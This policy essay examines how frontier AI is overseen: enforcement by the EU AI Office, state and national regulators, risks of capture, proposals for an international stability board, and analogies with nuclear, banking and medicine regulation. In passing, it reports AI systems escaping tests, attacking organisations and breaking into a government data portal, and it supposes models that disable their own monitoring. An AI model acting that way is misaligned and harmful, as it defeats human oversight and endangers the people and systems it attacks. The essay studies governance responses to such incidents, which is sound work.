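The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was not as simple as its title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about how they assess and reduce that risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the office, had found the office's approach very cooperative until then. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser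 to support its model testing.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about that summer's cyberattacks by AI systems that had gone out of control. These included the break-in at Hugging Face and a test in which Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

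The Commission evidently still had questions after receiving the answers. In November, it asked for a count of incidents and for an account of how both companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk reports that it also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

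Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises a legal question that may decide these cases: whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The Commission could therefore argue that the Act covers a developer's failure to foresee the escape, even if the escape itself was exempt. That argument is reasonable, and it would be stronger if the model was already on sale when the test took place. A court might still find it odd to fine a company for misjudging the risks of an activity that the Act exempts.

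Enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, suggests that any fine is a long way off. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023, within months of gaining the power to do so, and fined it €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, a case opened this month would end in December 2028, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have replaced the models involved several times. Corrective measures and binding commitments therefore matter more than fines.

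### Thirty-six people

The evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives slightly different figures, obtained from a Commission official two days later: 145 people in the whole office, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

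Whether 36 is enough depends on how closely the office wants to look. Suppose developers release 30 covered models a year. If three people spend 20 working days on each, the total is

30 × 3 × 20 = 1,800 person-days,

or about eight people working full time. If six people spend 60 days on each, the total is 10,800 person-days, or about 49 people, which is more than the entire unit. The office can therefore look briefly at every model or thoroughly at a few, but not thoroughly at all of them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That is surely right for now.

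Many of the Act's heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. A regulator that can't verify these claims will mostly get more of them when it demands documents. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including how much computing power they used and what their evaluations found.

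Politics may limit the AI Office as much as staffing does. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Nearly all the developers the office might punish are American. The commissioners who would approve a fine also have to consider tariffs, which a separate agency would not have to do.

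### California, New York, London and Washington

| Body | Legal powers | Funding and staff | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | Since 2 August 2026: documents, model access, corrective measures, fines | EU budget; 145 staff in July 2026 | Part of the Commission |
| California's agencies | Since January 2026: one office receives reports, the attorney general can sue | State budget; existing agencies share the work | Agencies answer to the governor; voters elect the attorney general |
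| New York's AI office | From January 2027: receives reports, makes rules, imposes small daily fines; the attorney general sues for larger ones | A levy on large developers; a new office | Reports to the superintendent of financial services |
| UK AISI | None over developers; tests by agreement | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Part of a government department |
| US CAISI | No mandate to collect incident reports or enforce rules, as of July 2026 | Federal budget; a unit of the standards agency NIST | Part of the Commerce Department, with a new remit since 2025 |

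SB 53 divides oversight between California's emergency office, attorney general and Department of Technology (Governor of California, 2025). The emergency office is the first to receive reports of danger but cannot order a developer to stop, and the attorney general must go to court to penalize one.

SB 813, which became law in September 2026, gives a role to a fourth agency, the Government Operations Agency. By 2028 the agency must begin designating independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. An early draft gave developers a strong incentive to take part. If a designated body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and anyone harmed by the model would have had to prove otherwise. Legislators were right to drop this presumption,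 because developers would have looked for the certifier that was easiest to satisfy.

The recommendations California published on 18 November go much further. According to the Governor, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, and could cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Gillian Hadfield, who proposed regulatory markets with Jack Clark, was one of four outside experts who advised on the report.

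None of this is law yet. The shutdown idea comes from a September executive order, which revived parts of the vetoed SB 1047 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Governor Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*). Legislators will have to decide who can order a shutdown. They rejected a dedicated commission when it was proposed for a voluntary scheme, but a power this large is a stronger reason to create one.

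New York's office will have fewer powers than California wants, but its powers are already in statute. Large developers must send it a summary of the risks from their internal models every three months. Those that are privately held must also name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the office can itself fine a developer only $1,000 a day, for failing to file that ownership statement or to correct false information. A year of such fines comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest developer subject to them.

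Large developers will pay assessments to cover the office's costs, according to a bill summary on BillTrack50. A levy like this protects the office from budget cuts. It also gives developers little influence, since they cannot take their money to another regulator.

Testing institutes without a statutory basis, such as those in Britain and America, depend heavily on the government of the day. British ministers have funded AISI generously, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI and moved its focus towards standards and innovation. Mehta notes that CAISI now concentrates on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. These priorities are sensible, but they leave out much of what worries people about loss of control, and the administration could change them without a vote in Congress.

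### Capture by industry

Officials who spend their days with a company's engineers come to see problems as the engineers do, and may hope to work there one day, so regulatory capture rarely requires bribes. The risk is high in AI because there are few developers, they pay far more than governments, and they know things about their models that nobody else does.

A body that must both promote and police an industry is especially prone to capture. The US Minerals Management Service collected billions of dollars a year from offshore oil drilling and inspected the rigs. In 2008 investigators found that staff in one of its offices had accepted gifts from oil companies. Two years later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The government then split the service into separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety.

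The AI Office has a similar mix of duties, since it works on both AI innovation and enforcement, and CAISI's full name is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither has had a comparable scandal, but separating the jobs before one happens would take little effort.

### Abuse by the state

An oversight body also learns things that a government could misuse, such as what unreleased models can do and how to get past their safeguards. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and, according to later press reports, used it for spying for more than five years without telling the company. Then somebody stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it. In May 2017 hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England.

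The director of the NSA now chooses which AI models come under President Trump's voluntary testing scheme. The agency has the expertise to judge a model's hacking ability, but it also has a reason to keep quiet about flaws the model finds, because it may want to exploit them.

A government can also use its power over developers to punish one it dislikes. During its dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which can shut a supplier out of defence work. In March 2026 the Governor of California (2026) ordered the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal labels of this kind. If the officer finds one improper, state agencies will get guidance on how to keep buying from the company. This lets one government check another, but California can protect only its own purchases.

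### Safeguards that work against each other

Most safeguards against one of these dangers make the other somewhat worse. Cooling-off periods, a mild example, make officials wait, usually for a year or two, before joining a company they have regulated, so that they have less reason to please a future employer. But they also weaken an official's threat to resign if a minister tells them to misuse a developer's secrets, because the official could not then work in the field. Paying officials while they wait would help with this and with recruitment.

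A matching rule for people who join from industry would do more harm. UK AISI lists leaders who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a ban on hiring recent employees of AI companies might have kept some of them out. Mehta's rule that such people stay out of cases involving their former company seems better for such a small field.

In-house expertise is probably the best protection against regulatory capture, because officials who can test a model themselves do not have to accept the developer's account of it. It also makes abuse easier, because a team that can find ways around a model's safeguards could pass them to an intelligence agency. The evaluators should therefore work outside the intelligence services, and the law should require them to report each flaw to the developer within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

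Limits on how the government uses developers' data protect developers from the state, but they can also hide regulatory capture. New York's office may share incident reports and risk summaries with other government agencies at its discretion, after weighing factors listed in the statute. A stricter law would allow sharing only for safety and enforcement, and would keep the material from officials who award contracts. But if nobody outside the regulator can see what a developer reported, nobody can tell whether the regulator was too lenient. An inspector who answers to the legislature and can read everything could watch for both misuse of the data and regulatory capture.

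Judicial review lets a developer challenge an order motivated more by a grudge than by safety, but it also favours whoever can afford the most lawyers. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power, and Intel was still contesting the case in 2024, when the EU's highest court upheld the cancellation of the fine. If one such case occupied six of the AI Office's 36 evaluators, six cases would occupy them all, and developers know this. Courts could reduce this advantage by deciding urgent cases within weeks and leaving safety orders in force until they do. Legislators could also let people outside the industry challenge a regulator that fails to act, since inaction is usually how a captured regulator does the most harm.

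A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless legislators renew it. This helps prevent abuse, because governments seldom give up emergency powers voluntarily. But it also helps an industry that wants no regulation, which then only has to persuade legislators to do nothing. In the United States, a 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, despite broad support. Congress took about six weeks to revive it.

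Legislators could avoid most of this conflict by making individual orders expire while keeping the regulator's basic powers permanent. If California adopts its shutdown power, for example, each order could lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it, while the duties to report incidents and submit to testing continued indefinitely. A cap on self-improving AI would need to last longer, perhaps six months at a time, because a developer could wait out a two-week limit.

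## What an international body could do

A national regulator has little power over a developer abroad. For example, no American reporting law required anyone to tell Australia that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare data portal. Andrew Bailey wrote in his August letter that "AI will not respect national borders" (quoted in Euronews, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy Bailey warns*, 2026).

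An international body could do five jobs. The ones that need a treaty will be much harder to set up, partly because the United States can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators voting agree.

| Function | What countries can do without a treaty | What would need a treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing on the science | Appoint a panel and publish its findings | Nothing |
| Setting standards | Agree on a text, then each write it into national law | A standard that binds countries |
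| Sharing warnings | Pass on whatever their own laws let them share | A duty to warn |
| Inspecting | Examine developers and governments that consent | A right to enter without fresh consent |
| Enforcing | Fine or exclude developers in their own markets | Penalties that the body itself imposes |

Even the first job can meet resistance. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. When it appointed the members the following February, the United States voted against the appointments.

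A treaty also doesn't guarantee compliance. The International Health Regulations require nearly every government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency, but the organisation can't punish a government that doesn't.

### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G20, a group of the largest economies, set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation after the banking crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and market supervisors from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international institutions and the bodies that write financial standards (FSB, 2026). The largest economies have three seats each and the smallest have one. Members decide by consensus, and a secretariat of a few dozen people in Basel prepares their work.

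The charter of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". Members promise to apply international standards and to undergo reviews by other members. In a country review, officials from several other members send the government a questionnaire, examine what it has done about earlier recommendations and draft a report. The full membership discusses the draft before the FSB publishes it. A government that ignores the report is not fined, but it suffers embarrassment and perhaps some suspicion from investors.

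The FSB gets more done when its members have agreed in advance what a decision will trigger. Every year it lists the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, 29 of them in 2025. It has no authority over these banks, but national supervisors make each one hold extra capital, at least 1 percent of risk-weighted assets, because their own rules already require it.

At a meeting in London on 1 June, members discussed sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, and how well countries were carrying out earlier reforms, according to the FSB (2026). FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) notes that the practices were not written for the risks of frontier models, though some would help with those risks.

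### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that a global "technology stability" body similar to the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would make sense. Carney became chairman of the FSB in November 2011 and later began a second three-year term, according to WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman*.

His AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea with G7 counterparts on 22 September, a few days after discussing AI safety with other G20 countries. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Solomon said the board would evaluate AI models before their release. That would make it quite different from the FSB, which does not test banks or approve financial products. Evaluating models requires engineers, computing power and access to unreleased systems, so a few dozen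 policy staff in Basel could not do it.

Canada's stance has shifted quickly. When AI minister Solomon took office in 2025, he said Canada wouldn't act alone on AI governance if the United States and China weren't interested, according to paNOW. In September 2026 he was advocating international rules, but when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, he talked about domestic policy instead. By 3 December he wanted a global tech stability board "very quickly" (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

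Canada has still not specified most of what would decide whether the board mattered:

- who could join, and whether it would start without the United States or China;
- who would run the tests, and who would pay for them;
- whether a developer would have to submit its models;
- what would happen if the board found a model dangerous;
- how the board would relate to the UN's work and to the FSB itself.

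The clearest support so far comes from outside government. Uuk reports that the open letter from The Future Society and other groups, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell also backed, asks EU leaders to support Canada's board. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) quotes an unnamed policy advocate who had met people working on frontier models in California and found that they wanted "middle powers to step up to the plate".

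Governments have backed a more general proposal. On 22 September, Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, called on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026)). Exploring such an institution is a much smaller commitment than joining Canada's.

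### The Manchester Compact and other routes

Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
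4. AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that the independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). This is the most concrete idea in the compact, and countries could try it without a treaty if developers agreed. Burnham also offered other governments the expertise of AISI, which is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

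Canada's board might apply the principles in the compact, but neither yet specifies what happens to a country or developer that falls short. The timetable is also slow. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months of 2026, so the models that leaders discuss in Manchester may be very different from those their officials are preparing for now. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law. That order seems wrong, because a country with a law in force has something to offer others in return for matching it. Britain's own testers also still can't demand access to a model.

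The EU has a law in force, which gives it more weight in international talks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, says the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that officials hope Donald Trump's losses in the midterm elections will help. The G7 is small enough to move fast but leaves out China. The G20 includes both the US and China but needs both to agree. The UN includes the countries that have no frontier AI developer but will still be affected by advanced AI.

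At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. He also called for openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). Summit participants also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. An international body that asks those countries to accept its standards may have to offer them something similar.

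### Inspectors with a right to enter

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for a stronger body. Countries that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors check it. If the inspectors' findings don't match the declaration, the agency's board can refer the country to the UN Security Council.

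In 1992, IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused them access to two suspect sites, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspections gave the world more than a decade's warning, but enforcement depended on powerful governments, which failed to agree on anything that worked.

An AI inspector would have a harder job than a nuclear inspector. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone.

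Large training runs are easier to find. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses 40 percent of that. In 90 days it performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ operations needs

10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips.

Inspectors could look for data centres of that size and check the operators' records. The inspectors would have little chance of finding a stolen copy of a model, which might need only a few machines to run. An inspection agency would therefore suit an agreement to limit training much better than one to stop misuse.

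Reaching political agreement may be harder than the counting. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in limiting the spread of weapons. American and Chinese leaders have not yet reached a similar view of AI. Hatz also reviews a study of American cooperation on nuclear safety, which found that sharing the more complex technologies required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI testing has the same difficulty, since a government that explains how it found a dangerous ability may teach a rival how to produce it.

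### Washington and Beijing

BNN Bloomberg reports that on the day the 20 countries issued their statement, Trump used his speech at the UN to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that he also had leading executives sign an agreement that month that focuses mainly on self-regulation. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which gives the EU new people to talk to, but they don't control foreign policy or hold two thirds of the Senate.

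American officials are more cooperative in technical bodies. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also chairs the FSB's committee on supervisory cooperation, and she publicly supported the practices on AI when they were released. An administration that would never join a world AI authority may tolerate a low-profile committee of experts. This is probably the best argument for Carney's choice of model.

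China is more willing to discuss international institutions, including ones it would host. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and suggested Shanghai for the headquarters. On 17 November 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president, met Carney in Shenzhen and agreed to strengthen cooperation on AI. The Canadian account of the meeting includes no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Carney had proposed ways of monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. The day after the meeting, he called the absence of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026)). China has not said publicly that it would let foreigners examine an unreleased Chinese model. Its willingness to allow this would be a better test of its position than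 its enthusiasm for a new organisation.

### A danger found in one country

Suppose a testing institute in one country finds that a new model can break into software that banks everywhere use to settle payments. A stability board should be good at sharing this warning among its members, because every member wants it and none has to give up any power to receive it.

In April 2026, after Anthropic revealed what Mythos Preview could do, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) gathered information about the risk from its members to share with regulators and central banks, Claims Journal (2026) reports. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB committee that monitors risks, said officials had "work to do" to assess how serious the danger was. They didn't need a treaty or a new organisation to do this because they already met regularly.

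But central bankers could share only what they had learned from Anthropic or their own governments. They could not test the model, tell Anthropic whom to warn or make a software company fix its product. A Technology Stability Board would help here if its members included national testing institutes that had agreed to report certain findings within, say, 48 hours.

It would also need strict limits on who gets the full details. If 24 members each gave the full method of attack to three people, 72 people would know it. If each of them had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 7 percent. If five people got the method and the rest learned only which software to protect, the chance would fall to 0.5 percent.

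The main doubt is whether an international body could act quickly enough. By 9 June, less than two months after the FSB began collecting information, Anthropic had launched a model of the same class for general use. The practices the FSB published that month were not designed for such models, and its chairman publicly called for action only at the end of August. Members may have warned one another privately much sooner, but a board that moves only as fast as its meeting schedule allows would often act too late.

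### A government that refuses to share

A government might know that its leading developer's newest model has disabled its own monitoring, and tell no one else. This is plausible, given that the American government has not shown its own public the rules it uses to review models.

A body built like the Financial Stability Board (FSB) can ask a government to undergo a review, and can arrange one if the government agrees. Because the body decides by consensus, that government also has a say in what the body publishes about it. Canada could improve on this model by not letting members vote on their own reviews.

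The board could also name countries that refuse to cooperate. In 2011 the FSB published a list of jurisdictions whose cooperation it had examined, and named Libya and Venezuela as uncooperative, neither of which was an important financial centre. Naming the United States or China would be harder, particularly if the board depended on them for money and access to models.

Other members would achieve more by agreeing in advance on a consequence for refusal, as bank supervisors did for the list of 29 banks. These members could treat any model from a refusing country as untested, and bar their hospitals, banks and power companies from giving it new critical work until a member's institute had examined it. Each member would act under its own law. The EU already has the power to demand access to models on its market.

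That would protect members from depending on a faulty model, but it would not stop an attacker abroad from using the model against them. It might also deprive members' banks of the best available defensive tools. A stability board mostly fails in this case, and a treaty body would probably do little better, because a government that refuses to share information can also refuse to sign a treaty.

### Does a body without powers change anything?

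An international body may be worth having even if it can't compel its members. The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards for banks, has the longest record to judge by. Under its charter, its decisions "do not have legal force", yet more than 100 countries adopted its first capital standard, published in 1988.

Countries had commercial reasons to adopt the Basel standards for bank capital. In 1987, American and British supervisors agreed on a joint capital standard and suggested that they might apply it to foreign banks. Japan's banks wanted to keep growing in London and New York, and Japan soon joined the negotiations. Under later Basel standards, the best-quality capital at the largest international banks rose from about 7 percent of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13 percent a decade later, although national regulators alarmed by the 2008 financial crisis might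 have raised requirements anyway.

Members have adopted the Basel standards unevenly. In 2014 the committee's reviewers judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU kept several of the exceptions they had criticised. In 2019 the United States exempted many mid-sized banks from Basel's full liquidity rule. Silicon Valley Bank was one of them when its depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, though it is uncertain whether the full rule would have saved it.

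Countries have also been late to adopt Basel III. The committee finished it in 2017 and eventually set January 2023 as the starting date. Canada began that year and the EU, for most of the rules, in 2025. Britain chose 2027, and the United States had no final version by the end of 2025. These delays can also hold back countries that started on time. In February 2025 Canada's supervisor stopped raising its output floor, partly because it did not want Canadian banks to compete against foreign banks that faced looser rules.

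Such standards therefore do have some effect, contrary to what sceptics claim, but a nine-year wait would make them useless for frontier AI. The Basel record is a reason to give a new board work that doesn't have to pass through 24 legislatures, especially issuing warnings and developing a common set of tests. For standards, the board would need a few large markets willing to act first and bar models that fall short from critical uses, much as London and New York did with banks. The EU could do this soon, but Canada's market is too small for it to do so alone.

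## What finance, nuclear power, aviation and medicines can and cannot teach

Nearly every proposal for regulating frontier AI borrows from the regulation of an older industry. Buffers and stress tests come from banking, approval before release comes from medicines and aircraft, and international inspection comes from nuclear power. A rule's success in its original industry, which supporters often cite, is evidence that it would work for AI only if AI shares the features that made the rule work there.

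### When an analogy supports a conclusion

A regulator who wants to borrow an instrument from an older industry should check that it would serve the same function for AI and that the conditions that made it work there also hold for AI.

Almost any analogy passes the first check if the function is described vaguely enough. Mehta's safety buffers are meant to copy the function of bank capital rules but not their form. If that function is to make riskier firms take more precautions, extra testing for riskier models serves it well. But capital also absorbs losses after something goes wrong, which testing cannot do. A regulator can therefore borrow the idea that requirements should rise with risk, but should not expect testing to protect the public as capital protects depositors.

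For the second check, six conditions matter most often.

| Condition | Banks | Nuclear power | Aircraft | Medicines | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A measurable quantity | Yes: capital and losses | Yes: radiation, pressure, temperature | Yes: loads, climb rates | Yes: doses, patients' outcomes | Partly: compute, but not trustworthiness |
| Frequent small failures to learn from | Yes for loans, no for crises | Yes: unplanned shutdowns | Yes: faults, near misses | Yes: side effects | Yes, but developers report few |
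| A stable product | No | Yes | Yes, between approved changes | Yes | No |
| Few sites or firms | Partly: a few giants, many small banks | Yes | Yes, for makers of large airliners | Partly: many makers | Yes for developers, no for open-weight users |
| Time for supervisors to judge | Usually, except in a run | Yes, except in an accident | Yes | Yes | Weeks or months |
| A backstop | Central bank loans, deposit insurance | Containment buildings, evacuation | Grounding the fleet | Recall | Partly: withdrawal, but not of copied weights |

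Few regulatory instruments need all six conditions. Confidential incident reporting, which worked for aviation, mainly needs frequent small failures and people willing to describe them. AI has plenty of such failures, so this is one of the safest instruments to borrow. Approval, as used for medicines, needs reliable tests and a product that stays the same, but frontier models keep changing. Banks also keep changing, so supervisors monitor the whole firm continuously, which makes banking a better guide than medicines on this point.

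Resident inspection is practical only when there are few sites to inspect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Dario Amodei has similarly called for evaluators with "employee-like access" at AI companies (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Placing three inspectors at each of eight developers would take 24 people, fewer than the EU's AI Office already has for evaluating models. These inspectors could see what a developer's staff see every day, but they could not monitor everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

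Seizing a dangerous medicine works as a backstop because medicines are physical, so nobody can drink a bottle that has been seized. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 the Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the poisonous throat medicine, and they recovered the remaining 234 gallons. Seizing one copy of an AI model would not stop people from using the other copies.

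### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Researchers have studied the nuclear comparison most. For the 2025 review, Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works mainly about AI risk or governance that explicitly drew on nuclear history. Hatz excluded works that did not engage with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations for AI. The remaining 43 fall into four groups, covering the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival states, international bodies and treaties, and domestic safety regulation.

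The analogy looks strongest for domestic safety regulation. Researchers in this area are fairly optimistic that AI regulators can adapt proven methods for inspecting plants, assigning liability and learning from incidents. Studies of the early nuclear years give more reason for caution. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time.

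The comparison looks weakest for an AI version of the IAEA. Most analyses stress that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that no event like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers that evaluations can supply evidence of the danger, and that training a frontier model takes expensive equipment and a lot of energy, even if the finished model is intangible. It also notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. This is a good reason not to dismiss a new body because it would start out weak, though the IAEA had decades to grow.

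Hatz's main conclusion is that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, identifies failed approaches to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is persuasive, but it does not show that a nuclear-style rule would work for AI. The selection of works also favours the analogy, since a writer who drew no recommendations from it would not have been included.

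Much of the criticism concerns comparisons with nuclear weapons. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) prefers the comparison with civilian nuclear power, where a private operator runs a useful but dangerous plant and an accident could cost more than the operator can pay. That is closer to a frontier developer's position.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how it works:

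1. Teams of INPO staff and specialists from other utilities inspect each plant against standards that often exceed the legal ones. Members lent more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006.
2. INPO gives the operator a confidential report and a numerical rating, and later checks that it has fixed the problems.
3. If the operator does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the operator's chief executive, and then to its board.
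4. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the operator's membership. It had never done so by 2007.

Suspension from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would hurt a utility by making insurance hard to obtain. The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

Each utility had a selfish reason to accept all this. Few members of the public could tell a careful operator from a careless one, so an accident at any plant could turn voters and regulators against them all. Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this predicament. After Fukushima, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for years, including those that had not had an accident.

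A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide bad news. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and they did.

The industry became much safer. In the early 1980s a typical plant ran at 63 percent of capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant ran at more than 91 percent, and most had no such shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures. Stricter federal rules and growing experience must also have helped. INPO's inspections also didn't prevent the most alarming near miss. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

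INPO is also backed by a regulator, the NRC, that can revoke licences. Trout describes a case in which INPO got a utility's top executives removed by passing damaging information to the NRC. Self-regulation of this kind therefore seems to depend on government regulation, and governments may be tempted to overlook this. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has partly justified plans for fewer federal inspections by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture.

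That culture may not last. Only one of the nine companies in the federal government's pilot programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Many of the newcomers have never built a reactor, and some think it is too early to commit. They may also have a fair complaint about INPO, which Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, calls a bloated monopoly controlled by large utilities that do not want new competitors.

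### Whether AI developers are hostages too

AI developers share some of nuclear operators' exposure to one another's accidents. Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could harm its business, even if its own models were not at fault (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The American security think tank CNAS (2025) compares optimism about AI with the public support for nuclear power that collapsed after the Three Mile Island accident.

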